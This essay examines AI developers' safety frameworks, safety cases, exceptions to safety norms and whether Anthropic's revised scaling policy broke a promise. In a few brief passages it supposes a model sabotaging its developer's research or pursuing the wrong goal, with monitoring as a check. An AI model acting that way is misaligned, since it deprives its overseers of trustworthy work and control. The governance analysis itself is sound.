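Safety frameworks mix rules and standards. METR reports that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, which are about as close to rules as these policies get. Microsoft prefers thresholds described in words because they allow flexibility while people are still learning how to assess the risks.

Anthropic's policy used to have more fixed rules. An early version told testers to spend 1% of a model's computing budget on drawing out its abilities, to leave a sixfold buffer before a danger threshold, and to run comprehensive tests about every three months. Anthropic dropped these figures in 2024, along with the tests it had specified in advance. It said that its best tests changed too often to fix beforehand, and that the three-month schedule had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. This is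 the company's own account of why it loosened rules that bound it, but it is believable. It resembles Cardozo's complaint about making drivers get out of their cars, since in both cases obeying a precaution undermined the safety it was meant to provide.

The 2026 policy mostly calls for arguments. For non-novel chemical and biological weapons, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Developers may need to show more as the danger increases. If it is only just plausible that a model could sabotage its developer's work, the developer might only need to show that the model isn't capable enough to do it. Later, the developer would need other evidence, for example from monitoring. Anthropic recommends these measures to the whole industry and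 binds itself to them only in certain scenarios.

Anthropic's "strong argument" wording is more definite than some alternatives. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of how to regulate frontier AI, gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle regulators might adopt. Anthropic's wording specifies who might cause the harm and how they might get hold of the model, though someone must still judge how strong the argument is.

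A rule with numbers in it can still require judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research. The company would count it as crossed if the pace of progress doubled for reasons that plausibly come from automating the work. If progress normally multiplies the effective scale of models by nine in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81. But someone still has to decide what the normal pace is and how much of the change comes from automation. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

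### How a safety case works

Engineers call this kind of argument a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, and companies have since written safety cases for aircraft, cars and hospitals, among other things.

To write one, a developer first lists the events that could cause harm and tries to make each impossible. Where it can't, it makes the event less likely or less damaging. The risk owner, who has the authority to accept the remaining risk, then decides whether to do so.

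Feakins and colleagues go through these steps for a model that knows too much about weapons. The model learned this from training data, which is too large to clean completely. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This doesn't always work, so the developer also trains it to reason about written safety rules before it answers. The finished safety case connects its top-level claim, that the system will not lead to a catastrophe, to the evidence for each step. A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the step that fails.

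Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Most safety cases proposed for frontier AI are about whether to deploy a finished model, and their main argument is that the model did nothing terrible in tests. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not just because it passed flight tests. Feakins and colleagues also find an AI safety case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results support it.

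It's also unclear which dangers should be listed, and in Hand's terms, a danger that nobody lists gets a probability of zero. One influential framework counts only catastrophes, which it defines by billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask who decides whether a model pursuing the wrong goal counts as a hazard before it causes that much harm. Mowshowitz raised a similar concern about Anthropic's first risk report, a 104-page document, and proposed on thezvi that future reports include a section on "Risks Not Considered" and the reasons for leaving them out.

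Even a complete list doesn't settle how much to trust the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found no standard guidelines for how developers should measure confidence in it, and thought credible numbers would be very hard to get. They recommend a systematic search for "defeaters", or reasons an argument might fail, with people from outside the company taking part. A developer that does this will at least learn which parts of its case are weak, even if it never arrives at a probability.

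A safety case can be wrong if nobody looks for risks. In 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The British military had outsourced a safety case for the Nimrod in 2004–05. In the speech *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the review of the accident, said this produced a large amount of paper calling the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not". The people who wrote the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and they missed obvious risks. Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety", and the review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases".

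Ryan Greenblatt has the same worry about AI. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that companies should publish reports that gather the evidence about how dangerous their systems are. He expects that an emphasis on safety cases would lead companies to write bad ones and make their staff less likely to look for evidence of risk. He still wants companies to try to write a safety case, but as part of a report that also criticises it.

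Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence of risk throughout development, and that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them. Their reply defends the method as engineers intend it to be used, but Greenblatt is predicting how companies will use it. The Nimrod safety case shows that even an established industry can badly misapply it. Anthropic has gone some way towards Greenblatt's proposal. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months and promises to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk".

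### Who judges, on what evidence, and when?

Cardozo's flexible standard helped Pokora, but whether he had been careful was for a jury with no stake in the answer to decide. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge their own company's case, and the officer also makes "judgment calls" about what the policy means.

A company's interests can bias its judgement even if it is honest. In the example of the $50 million delay, the decision depended on whether the delay would lower the risk by more than one in 20,000. A company that would lose $50 million by delaying will probably find the arguments against the delay a little more persuasive than it should. The people who would suffer the trillion-dollar loss are not there to argue for the delay. A fixed rule leaves less room for wishful thinking, which is a good reason to accept some of its rigidity.

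Independent judges can apply a standard unpredictably even when nobody is manipulating it. The Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, on British safety regulation, reports that different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation. When operators ask for clarity, regulators sometimes tell them that only a court can settle the point. Offshore safety cases also now run to between 400 and 800 pages, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. Still, an independent inspector has no particular reason to make mistakes that favour the operator.

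Anthropic has some checks on its own judgement. At least 200 employees see its risk reports unredacted, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic must also get an outside review when its report on a highly capable model (one that crosses the research threshold) leaves out so much that the public can't assess the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at other times. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, see almost everything, and may publish their disagreements.

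But Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, so in most cases the review depends on the company's judgement or on a request from the Trust. Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. One of Haddon-Cave's complaints about military safety cases was "audits of process only". Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and says it would probably be best if third parties eventually decided whose arguments were adequate.

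The timing of the judgement also matters. Courts judge negligence after the harm, when they know far more, and the prospect of paying damages can make people careful beforehand. This works for accidents involving barges and ice trucks. But a catastrophe might leave no company able to pay damages, and perhaps no court to award them, so catastrophic risk has to be judged before the decision, on worse evidence. Anthropic's outside reviewers receive a risk report within a week of its going to the board and have 30 days to comment. The company says it will try to move towards finishing these reviews before the board finishes its own, and may later require this. Since risk reports do not come out with each new model, a reviewer's objections could arrive when the public is already using the model.

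Anthropic calls outside review an experiment and says there are no well-established organisations to do it, which is a fair reason to start slowly. But its main objection to fixed tests was that they go out of date as models and methods change. That objection would not apply to a rule that an outside reviewer must report before a release, even if the reviewer had to use different tests every time.

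## When may a company apply a safety norm in one case and not in another?

A company that requires an outside reviewer to report before every release might want to skip the review for a minor upgrade, or for a version that only its own staff will use. Skipping it in either case would be selective application, which means applying a norm to some cases but not to others that appear to fall under it.

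Selective application is often harmless. A barman who asks a teenager for proof of age, but not a pensioner, has a good reason to treat them differently, because the norm is meant to avoid serving children. If he also serves his teenage nephew without asking, he has no such reason. Anyone who applies a norm must treat like cases alike, so they must justify an exception by pointing to a difference that bears on the norm's purpose, and most arguments about exceptions are about which differences do.

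### Hare's debtor

R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, built a theory of moral judgement around this requirement, which he called universalizability. By his definition, quoted in LeMasters's *Hare on Universalizability*, a moral judgement commits the speaker to making a similar judgement about anything exactly like its subject, or like it in the relevant respects. If I say that one company ought to delay a release, I must say the same of every company in a relevantly similar position. Hare thought that people who refuse to do this make a logical mistake by contradicting themselves.

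In his best-known example, A owes money to B, and B owes money to C, in a country where creditors can put their debtors in prison. B wants to say that he ought to imprison A, but that commits him to a principle about all creditors in his position, and so to the view that C ought to imprison him. B can't sincerely accept this, so he has to give up the judgement about A. The argument works even if C doesn't exist, because we can ask B about an imaginary case in which he is the one who can't pay A.

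B's most promising way out is to find a difference between the two debts. Perhaps A gambled the money away, while B lost his in a flood. Hare allows this, as long as B would accept the same distinction when it helped somebody else. B must be willing to go to prison if he were the gambler and his creditor had been unlucky.

An AI company might criticise a rival for releasing a model before its biology tests are finished, then do the same itself. It might defend this by saying that its engineers monitor their models more closely after release. That difference might be relevant, but only if the company would excuse a rival whose engineers monitored theirs just as closely.

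A universal norm can be very specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that Hare distinguished universality from generality, which people tend to confuse. A norm is universal if it doesn't single out any individual, and general if it covers a wide class of acts. "Always give true evidence" covers fewer acts than "always tell the truth", but it is just as universal. "No release without outside review, except to fewer than 500 vetted testers for less than a month" is also universal, but it would not be if the exception were "except by us". A safety policy with a long list of exceptions may therefore be consistent.

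The philosopher Don Locke complained that this is trivial, because it amounts to saying that cases are alike unless they are different. A company could always find some difference. For example, it could exempt every developer whose head office has a blue door, a rule that names no company but fits only the one that wrote it. Hare would ask the company to imagine that a rival had the blue door instead, and would say that the company can't excuse itself on that ground unless it would also excuse the rival.

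That deals with silly differences, but it doesn't stop a company that is willing to excuse everybody. Hare accepted that universalizability alone doesn't determine which moral judgements we should make, and admitted that his argument fails against a "fanatic" who thinks debtors deserve prison and would willingly go there himself. Likewise, a company that would be happy to see every developer skip biology tests is consistent but still reckless.

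Alasdair MacIntyre objected that some moral judgements are not universalizable. Captain Oates, an ill member of an Antarctic expedition, walked out into the snow to give his companions a better chance of surviving. We can admire him without thinking that anyone in his place ought to have done the same. MacIntyre's objection seems right about acts that go beyond duty. For example, a company that delays a model for longer than its policy requires doesn't commit itself, or anyone else, to delaying every later model for as long. But the objection doesn't help a company that wants to do less than its policy requires.

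### Can the same fact count both for and against a release?

Moral particularists doubt that good judgement depends on principles, however specific. Jonathan Dancy, who has done most to develop the view, argues that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and against it in another, a claim he calls holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason either way, depending on who is present and the occasion.

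If an AI model is good at finding security flaws in software, that is a reason not to release it to everybody, because criminals would use it to break into systems. It is also a reason to give the model early to the people who maintain the software, so they can fix the flaws before anyone exploits them. A company that made everyone wait longer for models that are better at hacking would be keeping those models from the people who most need them.

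Generalists, who think morality does rest on principles, reply that reasons may change direction in regular ways that we can write down. The rule "Give a model that finds software flaws first to those who can fix them" covers the case above. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two generalists, argue that Kant already treated happiness this way, counting the happiness an act would bring in its favour only if that happiness is compatible with duty. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents". That may matter for moral theory, but a company only needs to write down its exception before the case comes up, which it can often do.

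The two sides also disagree about special pleading, which is interpreting one's duties in one's own favour without noticing. Generalists recommend adopting principles before they conflict with one's interests and stating them in public, so that a convenient new exception looks bad. A smoker can always tell himself, correctly, that one more cigarette will make no real difference, and a company can say much the same about one late safety report. There is some evidence that public resolutions help people stop smoking.

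Dancy thinks the remedy for bad judgement is better judgement. To avoid favouring ourselves, he says, we have to "look again, as hard as one can" at the reasons in the case. Generalists think people are unlikely to manage this. AI companies face the further difficulty that the public, unlike an engineer who has seen the test results, usually has nothing to look at again. A company that says it judged each release on its merits may well be right, but it is asking outsiders to trust the judgement they have reason to doubt.

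Particularists can fairly say that principles make people inflexible. Dancy describes a familiar sort of person who won't make the decision the facts call for because it would be inconsistent with an earlier one. Much of the research comparing rules with expert judgement in other fields favours rules, but a principle with many qualifications takes much judgement to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that generalists still have to show that people who follow such principles are more predictable than people who rely on judgement alone.

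### Four questions to ask about an exception

A company can take Dancy's point about context and still give outsiders something to check. When it makes an exception to a safety norm, they can ask:

1. Did the company state the exception before it needed it?
2. Does the exception rest on a difference in risk?
3. Would the company accept the same exception from a rival?
4. Does the company also make the exception when following the norm would be cheap?

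Stating an exception early guards against special pleading. Asking about risk rules out companies that are consistent but reckless, since safety norms exist to reduce risk. Asking about rivals applies Hare's test with the roles reversed.

The question about cost is included because people can sincerely give a reason that isn't their actual motive. Suppose a company exempts minor upgrades from its tests on the grounds that they are harmless. If it skips the tests even in quiet weeks, it probably believes this. But if it tests minor upgrades when the testers have nothing else to do, and skips them when a launch is close, it is deciding which models to test based on the launch date.

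An exception without a real difference in risk is bad even if the company announced it years ago and would let all its rivals use it. Failing to announce an exception is easier to forgive, because nobody can foresee every case. In its published history of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late under its old three-month schedule and used the extra time to improve them. It had never announced an exception for improving tests, but a three-day delay is easy to forgive.

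A company may also consider how much a safety measure would disrupt its customers, as long as it doesn't choose a less safe measure to avoid that disruption. Under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic could use quicker interim protections if it couldn't put the full ASL-3 protections in place immediately, provided the interim ones gave the same level of assurance. Among the options that were safe enough, it would choose the one that disrupted customers least.

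### Minor upgrades and "experimental" models

The exception for minor upgrades in Anthropic's 2025 policy does well on all four questions. A new model needed a full round of tests only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model fully tested. That meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute (performance gains expressed as an equivalent increase in computing power) or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods.

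Anthropic published the exception in advance, with a numerical threshold. The exception rests on a difference in risk, because a slightly better model is less likely than a much better one to have acquired a dangerous ability. It applied whether or not testing would have been expensive, and Anthropic would have no grounds to complain if a rival adopted it. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full test for a model below the threshold.

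Comparing each new model with the last fully tested one stops a company from making a large improvement in small untested steps. If each of three upgrades multiplies effective compute by 1.7, the total increase after two is about 2.9 times, which is below the fourfold threshold. The third upgrade brings it to about 4.9 times, and the company has to run the full tests. The threshold is still a weak point, because nobody can be sure that a dangerous ability won't appear after a smaller increase.

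A company might open a new model to the public, call it "experimental", and publish the system card (its report on the model's abilities, tests and risks) a month later. The label doesn't change what the model can do or who can misuse it. The company could point to a lower risk if it had already defined an experimental release as one limited to a few hundred vetted testers, with close monitoring. But if anyone with an account can use the model, the exception isn't justified, and the delay keeps outsiders from checking the company's claims during the first month after release.

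"Not frontier" is a better reason for an exemption than "experimental". A model that is weaker than one the company has already tested and released probably adds little risk of catastrophe. But to show that the model is weaker at dangerous tasks as well as ordinary ones, the company has to run at least some of the tests it hoped to skip. It could also publish those results on the day of release, even if it thought a full system card unnecessary.

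### Trusted users and governments

Safety filters can block useful work. A laboratory developing a vaccine may need answers about a virus that a chatbot should refuse to give to strangers, and people who test a model's safety may need to see how it behaves with the filters off. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards if it first set criteria for doing so and showed that other controls gave an equivalent level of assurance. Those controls could include vetting the users, restricting access, monitoring them, keeping logs and having a plan for incidents.

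As written, this is a good exception. Anthropic stated it in advance and required other protections to make up for the missing filters, rather than assuming that trusted users are harmless. Anthropic would have little reason to object if OpenAI gave a vaccine laboratory access on the same terms.

In October 2024, Anthropic described an earlier, slightly looser plan in a non-binding note. When vetting partners who needed adjusted safeguards, it would consider how trustworthy the partner was and how beneficial its project would be. Trustworthiness bears directly on risk, but a very beneficial project can still be dangerous. If benefits can make up for weak vetting, important customers may get exceptions that obscure ones don't. The 2025 requirement of equivalent assurance rules this out, at least on paper.

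Outsiders can't tell whether the practice matches the paper, because they don't see who applied for access and who got it. The most informative comparison would be between a large customer and a small university laboratory with the same needs and controls. If only the large customer got access, revenue would probably be part of the reason.

Governments need the same scrutiny. A government may have strong security and a lawful reason for wanting fewer restrictions, but being a government isn't a safeguard in itself. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states with their chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programmes, so the company plainly didn't regard all governments as safe users.

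A government may also want to run a model on its own computers, where the developer can't easily monitor it or keep logs. Anthropic's policy required the company to document how a model would meet the same criteria in a partner's environment, and that is the right requirement here. An exception for a government is justified if the documentation shows equivalent control. If the developer can't see how the government uses the model, the exception depends on trust in officials, and the developer should say so. For classified work, outsiders will rarely be able to tell whether the developer has equivalent control or is relying on trust.

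### Restricted cyber models

Giving a model with advanced hacking skills only to selected defenders has an obvious basis in risk, which Dancy's holism helps to explain. This exception is also less suspicious than most because the company gives up sales by keeping the model from everyone else. But the company still has to choose the defenders, and it could choose those who pay the most.

Anthropic's 2025 policy set no fixed danger threshold for cyberattacks. The company said it would consider giving different users different levels of access to models that could help with such attacks, or releasing those models in stages, and that it would test them either before or after deployment. It said stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. This was reasonable while the company was still learning about the danger, but it left Anthropic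 free to decide almost anything later.

A company could make such a restriction easier to judge by publishing who qualifies as a defender, how long the head start lasts, and what must happen before wider release. It might say that maintainers of widely used software get a 90-day head start, whether or not they are customers. A rival could adopt the same terms, and anyone could notice if the company cut the 90 days to 20 when a competitor launched something similar.

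### Models used inside the company

A company often has a model for some time before releasing it to the public, and staff may want to use it during that period. The risk of misuse is lower then, because the company knows who its employees are and can monitor what they do, and a stranger trying to make a weapon can't ask the model for help. But limiting the model to internal use may increase the risk that it sabotages its developer's work, because that work happens inside the company.

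Anthropic's policy in 2025 made no blanket exception for employees, because it defined deployment standards as protections for use by staff as well as customers. It did make a narrower exception for training. If a model needed stronger protection, Anthropic could keep training similar or better models once it had secured them against theft, even if the safeguards for users weren't ready. A difference in risk supports this exception, at least for misuse, because people outside the company can't misuse a model they can't reach unless they steal it. Outsiders can't tell from the policy how staff actually used unreleased models.

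Anthropic's treatment of theft by its own employees is harder to defend. Its ASL-3 security standard was meant to protect the model weights from most attackers. Until May 2025, the only insiders whose theft it explicitly didn't cover were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. Anthropic then made what it called a minor revision, which extended this exclusion to anyone who had lasting access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

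Anthropic gave a risk-based reason for excluding outside attackers such as state hackers who specifically targeted the company. It expected further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't make those groups much more dangerous. It gave no such reason in the footnote excluding the insiders, and it is hard to think of one. An engineer with access to the weights has a better opportunity to steal them than most thieves, and could sell them to the people the standard was meant to stop. Risk therefore doesn't justify the exception, even though Anthropic published it.

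Anthropic's practice may still have been better than the standard required. The company said it was improving these protections as it prepared for higher levels of security. Its October 2024 plan included requiring several people to authorise access to the weights and making that access temporary. To describe the exception honestly, the company would have had to say that stopping such employees was too difficult for now.

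### The Gulf investment memo

The best-documented exception concerns money. In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that AI-powered authoritarianism seemed "too terrible to contemplate", and that democracies therefore had to be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrived. The next year, he told staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

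The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that Amodei admitted investment from the Middle East would enrich "dictators", called this "a real downside", and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for a business to follow. The Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without that money.

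Qatar's sovereign wealth fund then took part in Anthropic's funding rounds of September 2025, February 2026 and May 2026, according to Zawya. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) reports that MGX, an AI investment company controlled by Abu Dhabi's royal family, joined both 2026 rounds. GIC (2026), a Singaporean state fund that co-led the May round, lists MGX among the significant investors.

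Whether this was an exception depends on what the norm was. If the norm was that no authoritarian government should profit from Anthropic's work, Amodei openly gave it up. But the passage from his essay was about who sets the terms for AI, and a small shareholder doesn't do that. Tangermann reports in *So Much for Ethical AI* that Amodei also distinguished in the memo between taking Gulf money and building data centres in the Gulf. He thought it dangerous to hand authoritarian governments important AI hardware. A norm that allows taking their money but forbids giving them the hardware is as universal as any norm Hare discussed.

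A data centre carries more risk than a minority investment because the government hosting it could seize the chips. But the investment carries risk too. Amodei conceded that investors would gain "some soft power", because Anthropic might want more money from them later. He proposed to accept whatever money came without further conditions, and to hold firm if the investors asked for more. That plan is sensible, but holding firm is hard for a company that says it needs the money to stay on the frontier. The Intercept thinks the Emirati stake is probably small and its influence limited, so the investors may not have gained much soft power so far.

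It is less clear what Amodei would accept from a rival. In the memo he complained of a "race to the bottom", in which companies gained an advantage by growing closer to the Middle East. If he was objecting only to data centres, he could consistently accept a rival that took Gulf money and built nothing there. But if he was objecting to closeness in general, Anthropic was also doing what he complained about.

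The exception is hardest to justify on timing and cost. Anthropic had turned down Saudi money a year earlier, and Tangermann says Amodei cited national security. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) describes Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic "had previously ignored". If a passive stake held by an authoritarian state is safe enough to accept now, it was presumably safe enough in 2024, when Anthropic could more easily do without it. Saudi Arabia may differ from the other two monarchies in a way that matters for security, but the reason Amodei stressed was Anthropic's need for capital.

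Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the Abu Dhabi stake suggests Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism come more from cynicism than from a passion for democracy. Anthropic declined to comment. Tokson's conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. People also compromise sincere principles when keeping them becomes expensive, and Amodei told his staff plainly what he was giving up and why.

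Amodei expected accusations of hypocrisy and blamed them on commentators who didn't understand the issues. He has a point if they overlooked the difference between money and hardware. But Anthropic has kept using the broader language in public. In a May 2026 policy paper, it argued that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI, without mentioning that an authoritarian government owned part of the company. A reader would assume that Anthropic follows a stricter norm than it does.

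The ban on Gulf data centres is the best evidence that Anthropic follows some norm here. Amodei says companies gain a lot from closer ties with the region, so Anthropic is presumably giving up some benefit by keeping to the ban. Anthropic could make the rest of its position equally easy to check by publishing how large a stake such a government may hold, which rights it can never have, and which governments Anthropic would refuse altogether as investors.

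## Is a published safety policy a promise?

If Anthropic published a limit on how much of the company a Gulf state may own and raised it a year later, whether it had broken its word would depend on whether the first limit was a promise or only a plan. The same question arises about safety frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards, and its critics accused it of breaking its word.

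### What makes something a promise?

Suppose you want to be sure of a lift to the airport tomorrow. I know this, so to reassure you I say I'll drive you, and you don't book a taxi. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that if I deliberately give you an assurance you want, and we both know what I am doing, I must do what I said unless you agree to let me off. People have good reason to want assurances they can rely on, and mine would be worthless if I could drop it whenever it became inconvenient.

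A rival view, which David Hume originated and John Rawls developed, is that promising is a social practice with rules, and saying "I promise" is like making a move in a game. I benefit from the practice because people trust my word, so it would be unfair of me to break its rules. Defenders of this view object that Scanlon's account is circular. You will feel assured only if you think I have a reason to keep my word, and the obvious reason is that promises are binding. These defenders think the practice has to supply that reason.

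The two views mostly agree about people who believed Anthropic, but they differ about people who didn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, remarked that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in Anthropic's policy, a comment Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on thezvi. On Scanlon's view, Anthropic broke no promise to Yudkowsky because it had given him no assurance. On the practice view, it could still have broken a promise to him if publishing a "commitment" counts as promising.

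Companies also make statements about the future that are not promises. When one of these turns out to be wrong, the company owes people something different from what it would owe for breaking a promise.

| Kind of statement | Example | What the company owes if things turn out differently |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "Our next model will probably cross the threshold." | Nothing, if it had good evidence |
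| Plan | "We intend to finish the tests in March." | A warning to people who may be relying on it |
| Goal | "We aim to make our models impossible to steal." | A real effort and an honest account of the shortfall |
| Promise | "We will not release the model without the safeguards." | The act itself, unless the people it promised let it off |

Scanlon also defends a weaker duty, which explains why someone who shares a plan owes a warning if it changes. If I lead you to expect something and can see that you will lose by relying on it, I must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, even if I never promised. Suppose I only mentioned that I would be driving to the airport at six, and you made plans around it. I could meet this duty by ringing you the evening before to say I'm no longer going, but that would not be enough if I had promised.

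Suppose I promise to drive you somewhere at six. I am released if you agree to release me, or if a condition we agreed on, such as the car starting, isn't met. I am not released because the drive turns out to be longer than I thought. If my child has to go to hospital at six, I am justified in breaking the promise but not released from it, and I owe you an explanation and perhaps the taxi fare. A company that publishes a safety policy has a further problem, because nobody in particular can release it. Its board can approve a change, but the board is part of the company that made the promise.

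### How Anthropic's wording changed

In September 2023, Anthropic described its first safety policy as "a public commitment to a concrete framework" that would evolve over time. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stronger safeguards at each level. If a model was about to need safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training it until they were. The company expected the policy's most immediate requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" and committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

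The 2023 policy also required the board to approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental. It envisaged "a substantial loosening" only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible.

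Anthropic gave similar assurances elsewhere. In its announcement of the policy, it wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, described protocols that the company was "unilaterally adopting" and called "our commitment to pause" perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

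In October 2024 Anthropic restated the central commitment in stronger terms, saying it would delete a dangerous model's weights if it could not secure the model any other way. But it also added a much broader exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

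Two smaller changes followed in 2025. Anthropic had committed to define the tests for level 4 before it trained any level 3 model. According to the changelog it now attaches to the policy, Anthropic dropped this commitment in March 2025 because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Instead, it committed to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In its summary of the March update, Anthropic mentions the new commitment but not the one it dropped. It first activated level 3 safeguards in May.

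Also in May 2025, Anthropic excluded theft by employees with access to the weights from the security standard for those safeguards. It explained why in the changelog but not in the footnote. Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought they were more likely to get around the safeguards by tricking the filters than through theft of the model, and that few employees could steal one. This reason is based on risk but incomplete, because a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model.

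The largest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic split the policy into plans it would carry out regardless of what other companies did and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it publicly grades itself against.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | 2023: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" | 2026, on the industry-wide safeguards: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
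| Dangerous models made by rivals | 2023: this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be dangerous | 2024: "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| Theft by insiders | 2024: controls to "mitigate most insider risk" | 2025: controls to "mitigate basic insider risk" |
| Future safeguards | 2023: "difficult, binding constraints" | 2026, on the Roadmap's goals: "not hard commitments" |

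Anthropic then revised the policy four more times by July 8, 2026. Version 3.1 made clear that the company may still pause when the policy doesn't require it to. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. To cross it, a model now has to be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist, rather than just help significantly. But the threshold now covers weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, whereas the harm previously had to be far greater. Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to disclose when it redacts a public risk report, but it now only has to show the unredacted report to 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

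### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Habryka had been asking about what he saw as Anthropic's earlier broken promise not to advance the state of the art in AI. By his account, quoted on thezvi, many employees disputed that this had ever been a promise, but said he should hold the company to the policy.

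In a public exchange, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence about pausing, and called such criticism lazy. Hubinger has since said that he was describing what the conditions were, not claiming that they would never change. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, agrees that critics have taken the exchange out of context.

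But Thomas also concedes much of the critics' case. He says that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented the commitments as "much more ironclad" than the new version does. He thinks this showed poor judgement, including his own. Thomas supports the 2026 rewrite and has no obvious motive to exaggerate what his employer once promised, so his account is better evidence than the critics' recollections.

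Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepts that it was "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably. Karnofsky was not at Anthropic in 2023, and Habryka says he has been consistent about this throughout. Karnofsky thinks anyone should expect the first version of a completely new kind of policy to change drastically. Anthropic similarly says it always planned the policy as "a living document".

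The text supports part of this defence, because Anthropic said in 2023 that the policy would evolve. But Anthropic did not add the footnote explicitly warning about less careful rivals until October 2024. Anyone who relied on the policy before then had read about a rogue state and an imminent catastrophe, which is very different from ordinary commercial competition. People who joined Anthropic later have a weaker complaint, because they could have read the footnote.

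Anthropic did not invoke that footnote in 2026 either. It justified the rewrite by describing a future in which one careful developer pauses while others race ahead, and said this situation "has not yet arisen". It relied on its general power to amend the policy, so the dispute is about how far that power went. If I say I'll drive you to the airport, though we may need to adjust the details, I can change the pick-up time, but deciding not to drive you at all would not be an adjustment.

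Anthropic's best reply is that it only promised to follow whichever version of its policy was in force and to announce any changes. Thomas comes close to this when he says that Anthropic abides by its published policies and that people should criticise it loudly when it doesn't. On this reading, the rewrite broke no promise. But in 2023, worried people wanted to know whether Anthropic would stop if its models became too dangerous, and the company and its staff told them it would. Anthropic therefore made a promise to at least some of these people and later dropped it without their consent.

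Whether Anthropic was right to drop the policy is a separate question. Habryka himself thinks the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word. These views don't contradict each other. The parent who drives to the hospital is in the same position, except that the parent didn't foresee the emergency.

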